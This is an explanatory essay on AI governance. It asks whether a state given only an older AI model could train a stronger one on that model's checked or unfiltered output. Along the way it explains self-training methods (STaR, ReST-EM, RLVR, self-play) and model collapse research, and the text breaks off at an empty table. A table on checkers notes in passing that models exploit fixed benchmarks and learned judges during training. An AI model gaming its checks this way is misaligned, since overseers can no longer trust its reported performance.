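# The limits of improving an AI model on its own generated data when only older models are shared

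## What a recipient of an older model has to work with

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then produce text, such as answers, computer code and mathematical proofs. Because the output is also text, a developer can train a new model on what an old one wrote. Self-training means training a model on text that it, or an earlier version of it, generated.

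Training on generated data matters for international AI agreements that would let countries use good models but not the best ones. The *served model* is the older, weaker model that a country may use, and the *withheld frontier* is the set of best models at the time, which it may not use. The *recipient* is the state, company or laboratory that gets access. Sharing older models is fairly safe if the recipient would find it hard to use the served model's output to train a better one, but withholding the newest models achieves little if this is easy. The difficulty depends largely on what else the recipient owns and on what "better" means.

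The reasons for sharing AI are partly generous and partly strategic. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that sharing could bring economic growth to countries that would otherwise wait for the technology, and that many states don't want to depend on foreign systems. Leading states also have reasons to share, because they can make access conditional on accepting safety rules, and because a rival that expects a share of the benefits has less to fear from losing a race. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats shared AI resources as a way to draw in states that are not at the front. The usual precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament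 and to share peaceful nuclear technology under inspection (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

*Sharing the AI windfall*, a forum post on what the United States could offer, concentrates on benefits that would let the country keep its lead, and classes unmonitored access to its top models as sharing power. An older model is easier to offer because it falls on the benefits side of this division. Clare, Manning and Dennis also distinguish sharing access to finished systems from sharing the means of developing them (chips, data, expertise). Sharing the means of development worries security officials more. Self-training could blur this distinction by turning access to a finished system into a means of development.

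Something close to an older-models-only regime existed briefly in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, and left all its other models running. The US government lifted the restrictions within weeks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Although nobody had negotiated the cutoff, it left foreign users with roughly the access that an agreement to share only older models might give them.

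### Training a model and running it

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training in stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a *base model*. The term can also refer more loosely to whatever model a given round of training starts from. This looser sense is more useful in work on self-training, because measuring a gain requires a starting point.

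Post-training comes next and needs much less computing power. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, which adjusts the weights to make similar text more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt gets a score, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the score from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a sum with the known answer.

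Running a model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. But somebody can save the answers it produces and use them as training data, so using a model is not entirely separate from training one.

*NgramRL* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning, breaks a training step into three parts: the model generates a group of *rollouts* (complete attempts) for each task, a scorer grades them, and an update changes the weights. It reports that generating rollouts, which only requires running the model, sometimes takes more than 70% of a step's time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a model training on code, 91% for one training on mathematics, and over 95% with a length limit of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) or more. The lowest figures come from *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), whose test on 16 chips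 gave 49% for ordinary answers and 58% for long reasoning. The set-ups differ too much for a meaningful average, but in all of them generating rollouts takes about half the time or more. A recipient that may run a served model freely can already do that part, but it may lack a way to score the results and a set of weights to change.

Most proposed controls built into AI chips target training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Monitors can currently tell training from inference by their different patterns of computation, but the paper warns that this may become harder.

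The volume of text is not an obstacle either. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives rough numbers of ten trillion tokens of training text for a model of the GPT-4 generation and a thousand tokens per answer. Ten billion answers would therefore match the whole training set. A country of 50 million people, each asking ten questions a day, would receive that many answers in 20 days. Ensuring quality is harder. Ord suggests having a model write large numbers of proofs and programs, keeping the correct ones, and adding those to the training data for the next base model. Essays can't be checked for correctness in the same way, but a developer could run several rounds of editing and keep only the best results, with less certainty about what that selection favors.

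### Imitation and checking

The simplest way to use another model's answers is to copy them. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. It can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. It also points out that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art. A recipient of an older model faces the same limit at a lower level of capability, because the served model is the teacher and plain imitation aims only to match it.

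Aiming higher requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. A *checker* is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, a set of software tests, an answer key, or another model used to assess the output. Some checkers are more trustworthy than others. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call a checker a "verifier" only if it is guaranteed to be sound, and call the rest "judges". They rank the available signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of its own outputs at the bottom, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked signals.

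A checker is useful because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. If a model writes a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, a proof checker can pick it out, giving the recipient a better example than the model usually produces. Training loops that use checkers this way differ mainly in how they find such examples and what they do with them.

### Three kinds of recipient

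*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways to let a partner country use a model. The owner can keep the model on its own machines and let users send and receive text through an API, or it can transfer the model to a licensed body in that country, which could then fine-tune it. It makes a large difference whether an API user also has another model, so there are three cases to distinguish: API access alone, API access plus another model, and possession of the transferred model.

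A *text-only recipient* can use the older model through an interface and has no other model. It can ask the same question a thousand times and keep the best reply. Ord, drawing on earlier studies, estimates that using ten times more computing power when running a model often helps as much as using three to ten times more in pre-training. The benefit is greatest on tasks with checkable answers, and many methods plateau. But the text-only recipient has no weights to adjust, so it cannot train a model on the good answers it collects. It could in principle build a model from scratch, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system this way now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a recipient that had built any usable model would no longer be text-only.

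A *recipient with its own base model* has the interface plus a model whose weights it controls, which it either built itself or took from the open-weight models that anyone may download. This is probably the normal case. Clare, Manning and Dennis note that open models have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times across more than 150 countries. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open model family, and warns that cut-offs like the one in June 2026 may push more countries the same way. A text-only recipient therefore probably lacks chips or engineers, or has promised not to train.

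Progress is easy to misread in this case because the recipient's gains start from the level of the model it trains itself. If that model begins well below the served model, it can improve greatly and still only match what the recipient could already use through the interface.

A *weight-holding recipient* has the served model itself. It can repeatedly have the model generate attempts and train it on the successful ones, with no provider counting the queries. It still has to supply chips, tasks and checkers. A customer has an intermediate level of access if the owner keeps the weights but runs fine-tuning jobs on request, since the customer can train the model only as much as the owner allows.

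### Counting attempts with pass@k

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so "can it solve this problem?" has no single answer until someone says how many attempts it gets. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

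pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a whole test, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the measure for Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. They showed three sample problems that Codex had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving in a single attempt. On the third, a hundred attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give more than 99%. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in their test with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with a hundred.

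Nobody knows *p* exactly, and putting a rough estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead drew 200 attempts per problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated how often a random batch of *k* from those 200 would include at least one correct attempt.

The higher figure depends on knowing which of the hundred attempts is right. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. Choosing among a hundred attempts by running the tests raised this to 77.5%, but choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability raised it only to 44.5%, so most of the gain from repeated attempts depended on the tests.

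*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as *k* grows, the score approaches the share of problems on which *p* is above zero. This suggests defining a model's *reach* as the set of problems it solves at least once when allowed very many attempts. The definition needs a limit on attempts, because a language model typically gives some minute probability to almost any string of text, so with unlimited attempts nearly every problem would count. It also needs problems that are hard to guess. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing would get nearly every question right at least once in 20 tries.

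### Three bars

Whether a recipient has trained a "better" model depends on the standard of comparison. The lowest standard is the older model's performance with one attempt per problem. The second is the range of problems the older model can solve given many attempts. The third is the performance of the newest models, which are not shared.

A model's reach can far exceed its ordinary performance. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems. One run solved 29% of them, and all 32 together solved 46%. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Epoch AI, a research group, guessed that the total would level off below 50%. Its staff then had the model try ten of the unsolved problems another hundred times each, without success. Some of the problems that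 seemed out of reach may have been faulty, since the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records corrections to 123 problems in that part of the test and the removal of five. Reach also depends on a model's tools. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other had.

In an invented example, a ministry receives a served model and tries it on 100 programming tasks. The model's success rate per attempt is 90% on 40 of the tasks, 10% on another 30, and zero on the last 30. With one attempt per task, it solves 39 on average (36 plus 3). With a hundred attempts per task, it is almost certain to solve all 70 tasks that it can ever solve. The ministry, which holds the weights, then trains the model on its own correct programs. This raises the success rate to 95% on the 40 easier tasks and 60% on the 30 harder ones,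 but it remains zero on the rest.

| Model | Tasks solved, one attempt each | Tasks solved, 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Served model | 39 | 70 |
| Ministry's retrained model | 56 | 70 |
| Withheld frontier | 85 | 95 |

The ministry can truthfully announce a gain of 17 tasks over the model it received. The gain is useful because one attempt takes far less compute than a hundred. But the new score of 56 is below the 70 tasks the served model solved at least once, and further below the withheld frontier's 85. More training of the same kind would not close the gap to the frontier, because even perfect reliability on those 70 tasks would leave the model 15 short. To match the frontier, it would have to solve at least 15 tasks that the served model never solved. Researchers disagree about whether, and when, training on a model's own output can do that.

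The order of the bars could change. If the withheld frontier model solved only 65 of these tasks on its first attempt, the old model with a hundred attempts and a good checker would beat it without any training, though the frontier model could also make a hundred attempts. The top bar also changes over time because it represents the best withheld model at the time. A recipient that needs a year to catch up with today's best model will then be compared with next year's best model.

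## How a model is trained on its own checked output

Methods for training a model on its own checked output share a basic cycle. The model attempts problems, a checker accepts some of the attempts, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Many of these methods have names beginning with "self", which only means that the process runs without continuous human supervision, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues explain in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026). Checkers and even teacher models may still come from outside, and a recipient of a shared model would have to get them separately.

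### Filtered sampling

The simplest method is *filtered sampling* followed by fine-tuning. A developer takes a set of problems with known answers, has the model write several solutions to each, throws away those with wrong final answers, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The problems and answers come from outside the model, but nobody has to write worked solutions.

The amount of training data this yields depends on *p*, the success rate per attempt. For 16 attempts per problem, the pass@k formula gives these results:

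| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Problems with at least one correct solution | Correct solutions per problem, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 14.4 |
| 0.1 | about 81% | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | about 1.6% | 0.016 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

Problems in the top row supply most of the data, but the model already solves them nine times in ten, so it has little to learn from them. At a success rate of 0.001, a correct solution would be a valuable example, but the developer would need about 1,700 attempts per problem to reach the same 81% yield as at 0.1. At a success rate of zero, no number of attempts would produce anything to train on. The most useful problems are therefore those the model usually fails but sometimes solves.

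Training on problems the model solves 10% of the time may raise its success rate on related, harder problems from 0.1% to 10%, which makes them useful for training in the next round. This is the main reason to repeat the cycle.

*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) gives an example of a model stuck near the bottom of the table. The model had to sort words into categories. When only exact matches earned a reward, its average reward stayed close to zero for 100,000 attempts. When answers of similar meaning earned partial credit, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5, though this is a similarity score, not the share of correct answers.

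### STaR and rationalization

The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, adds a way to get examples from problems that the model fails. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, began with a large set of questions and answers and about ten examples of written reasoning. The loop has four steps:

1. The model sees the worked examples and writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The developer keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
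3. For each question the model got wrong, the developer shows it the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. This step is called *rationalization*. If the reasoning does reach the answer, the developer deletes the hint and keeps the example, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept, then uses the result to start again at step 1.

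Each round restarts from the original weights, and only the training data carries over. The restart is meant to avoid overfitting, in which the model learns the quirks of the training examples instead of a general skill.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, very small by today's standards. On CommonsenseQA, a test of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it. A fine-tuned GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, GPT-J scored 3.1% when prompted, 5.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.7% with STaR. Rationalization accounted for only 0.6 points of the gain.

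The third task was adding numbers of up to five digits. GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums began below 1%. After 16 rounds of STaR, its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written reasoning. Without rationalization, the model generally became good at sums of one length only after it had become good at sums one digit shorter, which is consistent with training gradually extending the range of problems it could solve. With rationalization, it improved on several lengths at once.

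GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not improve through the loop even on arithmetic, because its initial answers were no better than chance.

Yes/no questions caused a different problem. A model that guesses gets half of them right, so the filter accepts a lot of reasoning that has nothing to do with why the answer is correct. Even on five-option questions, one guess in five passes. Judged by success rate alone, a yes/no question that the model can only guess at looks ideal for training, because its *p* is 0.5.

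### Expert iteration, from board games to proofs

STaR was inspired by *expert iteration*, which Anthony, Tian and Barber developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Their system combines an apprentice, which is a neural network that picks a move quickly, with an expert, which is a slower program that explores thousands of possible continuations before it picks a move. The expert uses the apprentice's suggestions to decide which continuations to explore.

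In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce varied positions, the expert chooses a move in each position, and the apprentice trains to imitate those choices. The improved apprentice then guides the expert's next search. The system starts with only the rules of Hex and generates all its own training data.

An apprentice that learns by imitation is usually limited by its expert's strength. That limit still applies within each round, but it rises between rounds because searching makes the expert stronger than the apprentice it relies on. Anthony and colleagues found that later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts. Their final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both searched for 10,000 steps per move.

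For a language model, the expert corresponds to the model with many attempts and a checker, and the apprentice to the same model with a single attempt. One round of training mostly moves the single-attempt score towards the many-attempt score. The model can keep improving only if the many-attempt score rises too.

AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known success of this approach. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go and started it from random weights. The network learned to predict the moves its own search preferred and the result of the game. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Training took a lot of hardware, with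 5,000 specialised chips generating the games and 64 training the network.

Board games suit this method unusually well. The rules determine the exact result of every finished game, and an opponent of equal strength is always available, so the problems get harder as the player improves. Mathematical proofs can also be checked exactly, but there is no opponent to keep the problems at the right difficulty. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that a system facing a theorem that is too hard has no obvious way to set itself an easier one. They therefore supplied theorem statements of varied difficulty, without proofs.

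The model first learned from human proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It then searched for proofs of the statements it was given, trained on the proofs Lean accepted, and searched again. By the ninth round, it had generated more than 90% of its training data itself.

One experiment used 5,600 computer-generated inequalities at seven levels of difficulty, plus another 100 easy ones with human-written proofs. The model that was retrained between rounds proved six inequalities at the hardest level, while the same starting model, searching repeatedly without retraining, proved none. So training on easier problems can help a model solve problems it did not solve at first. But the comparison allowed only one proof search per statement in each round, so the original model might have found some of these proofs with much more searching.

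The gains also carried over to competition problems outside the training set. With 64 attempts at each problem, the share of problems the model proved rose from 41.2% to 47.3% on one half of the miniF2F benchmark and from 33.6% to 36.6% on the other. To get these gains, Polu and colleagues had to write 327 suitable statements in Lean by hand, and the model eventually proved 100 of them.

### ReST-EM

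*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a simpler version of the cycle to PaLM 2, Google's family of much larger models. The method, ReST-EM, alternates between two steps. In the generate step, the model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each programming problem, and an answer key or a set of tests checks them. In the improve step, the original model trains on the accepted solutions, with at most ten per problem so that easy problems don't dominate. The improved model then generates the next batch.

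"EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure, and the mathematics shows what the filter does. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes solution *y* to a given problem. Let *r*(*y*) be 1 if the checker accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* again be the model's overall chance of success. The accepted solutions then follow the distribution

*q*(*y*) = π(*y*) × *r*(*y*) / *p*

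Filtering reduces the probability of every wrong solution to zero and makes every correct one 1/*p* times as likely, where *p* is the model's success rate. If the model succeeds one time in ten, correct solutions are ten times as common in the training data as in its ordinary output. But a probability of zero stays at zero, so the filter cannot add a solution the model would never write. Any gain beyond this reweighting has to come from generalization, when training on one problem changes how the model handles another.

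ReST-EM improved accuracy on new problems by about six percentage points in both mathematics and programming. The gains were largest on mathematics problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, which fits the sampling example. Repeating the cycle also helped in mathematics, where three rounds gave 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many samples. In programming, which had only 2,342 training problems, most of the gain came in the first round. A second round made the results worse, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. A recipient with plenty of computing power could therefore still run short of training problems.

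Singh and colleagues also found that a model did better when trained on its own solutions than on human ones, in a comparison using about 5,000 questions with one solution to each. They suggest this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would normally write. A smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger one's accepted solutions than from its own, which is relevant to a recipient whose model is weaker than the served model.

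The STaR and ReST-EM experiments led to different conclusions about how to get more examples. Zelikman and colleagues found that drawing more varied answers let in too much faulty reasoning, so they preferred rationalization. Singh and colleagues drew many varied answers and dropped rationalization, because in early tests it produced more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. PaLM 2 was far more capable than GPT-J, so perhaps more of its correct answers came from sound reasoning. In both cases, an answer key checks only the final answer, so filtering can't remove faulty reasoning that reaches a correct one.

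### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In ReST-EM, the model that writes the solutions stays fixed for a whole round, whereas RLVR updates the weights after each small batch of rollouts and uses the updated model to generate the next batch. RLVR aims to maximise the average reward over all problems and rollouts, where the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), for example, the model has to find a path through a network and write it in a marked box, and a short program compares the boxed answer with the true path.

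STaR roughly approximates the same procedure. Zelikman and colleagues show that when failures earn zero, they drop out of the basic formula for updating the weights, as if they had been filtered out. Many newer methods also learn from failures. They compare each rollout's score with the average for its group, then make above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all 16 rollouts succeed, or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. So RLVR also depends on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

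As with filtered sampling, the outside inputs are problems and a way to score the attempts. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers replace the answer key with a majority vote among the model's own answers. The model then checks its own attempts.

### When the model also writes the problems

In *self-play* for language models, the model writes both the problems and the solutions. The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues describes two such systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which start from a single base model and use no human-written tasks. A "Challenger" learns to write problems at the limit of what a "Solver" can do, and the two improve together.

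In programming, a model can be trained on its own checked output without an answer key. The model writes a short program and an input, a computer runs the program to find the true output, and the model then tries to predict that output without running the program. Only the code execution comes from outside the model.

Chen and colleagues report that self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the answers, as in formal theorem proving. But it is unstable, and they cite a study in which training collapsed unless something controlled which problems entered the training set and something external tied the rewards to reality. The Challenger may also settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it rewards, leaving the Solver with too little variety. Self-play could therefore spare a recipient the work of collecting problems but would still require a trustworthy checker.

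### Where the new information comes from

A model's text does not come with reliable labels for which parts are right, and the checker supplies those labels. Information theory gives a measure of how much each one adds. If attempts succeed with probability *p*, one verdict carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. This comes to 1 bit at *p* = 0.5, about 0.47 at 0.1, about 0.011 at 0.001, and nothing when success is impossible or certain.

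Strictly speaking, whether a proof is valid follows from its text and the rules of logic, and which chess moves are good follows from the rules of chess. But the model can't reliably work these out in one attempt. Proof checkers and search programs do the extra computation, and training stores some of the results in the model's weights.

Checking a model's output provides little information for training. According to *sft v rl* (2025), John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines estimated that 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems provide at most about 320,000 bits. In pre-training, the model learns from every token, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an attempt of many thousands of tokens may receive a single verdict. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord estimates that moving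 from pre-training to RLVR cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour a great deal with only a small amount of information, if that information selects a generally useful way of working. A count of bits therefore doesn't settle whether the method can only bring out behaviour that the base model already has, though some people conclude that it can't do more. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the problem that the method's striking success poses for that conclusion. Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts, however, because a model might need a huge number of guesses to find an unfamiliar fact that one sentence of ordinary training text would have stated.

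### Which checkers work best

The ranking of checkers by Chen and colleagues has four levels, with the most reliable first.

| Checker | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | Cover relatively few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Software tests, compilers, benchmarks | A wrong program can pass, and models eventually exploit any fixed benchmark |
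| Learned judges | Reward models, language models used as graders | Limited by the judge's own competence, and training can exploit its errors |
| Intrinsic signals | The model's confidence, agreement among its answers | Cheapest to use and easiest to game |

An answer key fits best on the second level, since it is reliable for checking the final answer but can't be used to tell a lucky guess from correct reasoning. The less reliable checkers cover more tasks. For example, a language model can grade an essay or a business plan, which is impossible with a proof checker.

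The survey describes the link between higher-ranked checkers and stronger self-improvement as a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". This caution is justified because the survey compares papers on many different tasks. A proper measurement would run the same training loop on the same tasks with each checker in turn. The best checkers are also concentrated in mathematics and programming, where progress is easiest to demonstrate, so some of the pattern could come from the subjects rather than the checkers.

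Still, there is good reason to expect a causal link, since training on wrongly accepted answers reinforces their mistakes. Under an agreement that withholds the newest models, a recipient would already have some of the best checkers for mathematics and programming, because anyone can download Lean and most compilers for free. But for tasks such as medical advice or policy analysis, the recipient might have to rely on human experts or on the served model's own judgment.

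## What happens when a model is trained on its own unfiltered output

If the developer keeps every answer, *r*(*y*) and *p* are both 1, so the formula for filtered training data reduces to *q*(*y*) = π(*y*). The model trains on its own answers in the same proportions as it already writes them.

To make an answer *y* more probable, fine-tuning moves the weights along the gradient of log π(*y*), written ∇ log π(*y*). Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that these adjustments cancel on average if the examples are exact samples from the model itself:

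Σ π(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*) = Σ ∇π(*y*) = ∇ Σ π(*y*) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. On average, the training pushes the model towards neither better nor worse answers.

A training set is a finite sample, so by chance it contains too much of some things and too little of others. The next model learns these sampling errors, and its own output adds new ones. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on unfiltered model output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

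### Why rare cases go first

Suppose a phrase makes up one in every 1,000 phrases that a model writes, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 phrases. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the phrase is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A phrase that makes up a tenth of the text has practically no chance of being missed. If a phrase is missing, a model that simply copied the frequencies in its sample would give it a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain could recover it. Neural networks seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, so they should lose rare phrases more gradually.

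Forgetting can also be very slow. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) studied a model that only copies word frequencies. They proved that a word which occurred λ times in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/*k*) chance of surviving *k* rounds. A word that occurred 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds. By their bounds, a word that occurred once in a large text has a 1% to 3% chance of surviving that long.

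### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a bell curve. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures the curve's spread. The first curve has mean μ and variance σ². In each round, we draw *n* numbers from the current curve and fit a new curve to them, using their average x̄ as the new mean and their average squared distance from x̄ as the new variance.

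For any set of numbers,

Σ(*x*ᵢ − μ)² = Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)² + *n*(x̄ − μ)²

The left side is *n*σ² on average. The average x̄ varies around μ with a variance of σ²/*n*, so the last term is σ² on average. This leaves (*n* − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by *n* gives the expected variance of the new curve:

σ² × (1 − 1/*n*)

The variance shrinks because x̄ lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. After *t* rounds, the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/*n*)^*t*. After 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance is left with 100 numbers per round, and 99% with 10,000.

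Statisticians often correct for this shrinkage by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1 if the process continues forever. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage increases and decreases produce a net loss. For example, a 50% increase followed by a 50% decrease leaves 75% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant while the variance in a typical run shrinks. According to Suresh and colleagues, the number of rounds it takes for the variance to collapse grows roughly in proportion to *n*.

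### The Nature paper and the reply to it

In *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported an experiment on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta that was small even then. They first fine-tuned it on real Wikipedia text. They then took each block of 64 tokens in that text, had the model write the next 64, and used the results as a training set of the same size for the next generation. They repeated this for several generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

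Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on real text lowered OPT-125m's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. Training on generated text then raised it, by what the paper describes as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean a rise of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28, but either way the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than the original OPT-125m did. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, predictions worsened only slightly.

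The later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, but also some that it would never have written. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about translation into more than 100 languages. The models produced text by searching for highly probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to their probabilities, which may have contributed to the narrowing.

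Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data when they train a new model. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original set, and a fresh model was trained either on the new set alone or on every set so far, including the original. Each generation got worse at predicting the original stories when the new data replaced the old, but later models did as well as the first or better when the data accumulated. Models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the extra volume of data alone doesn't explain the difference.

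Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *E* is the error of the first model, the error after *n* rounds is:

- *E* × *n* when new data replace the old
- *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) when data accumulate

After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second. In the second case, it cannot exceed π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, because the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total, and squaring the error reduces the effect of their noise to 1/*i*².

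Keeping the original data limits the damage but doesn't improve the model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), citing earlier work, notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of faces, the error rose gradually even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

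### Disagreement over the word "collapse"

Some of the dispute is about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse". Some papers use the term for any increase in error compared with training on real data, and others only for error that grows without limit. Others use it for shrinking variance, the loss of rare cases, or the appearance of content that the original data could not have contained. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

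In the proof about the bell curve, the curve's variance shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean drifts a little further at random in each round. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the shrinking variance doesn't cause this growth, though the proof is easy to misread that way.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that disastrous collapse is unlikely for developers who train on web text, because real data remain available and data collections keep growing. They expect models to lose some rare content but can't say how much. Schaeffer and one coauthor also worked on the 2024 reply, so the paper isn't a neutral review, but its point about definitions still holds.

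The argument that real data remain available applies less clearly to a country that receives a model's weights, because it may not also receive the text the model learned from. It could mix in public web text, but if it trained only on the model's output, its training would resemble the replacement experiments that Schaeffer and colleagues call unrealistic.

### The OLMo-2 study

Most of these experiments used very small models, but *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, a family of capable open models whose training data are public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote one billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. The updated model wrote the text for the next round. The model started each passage either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of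 a passage in its original training data.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the models on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading. The average scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Model and prompt | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
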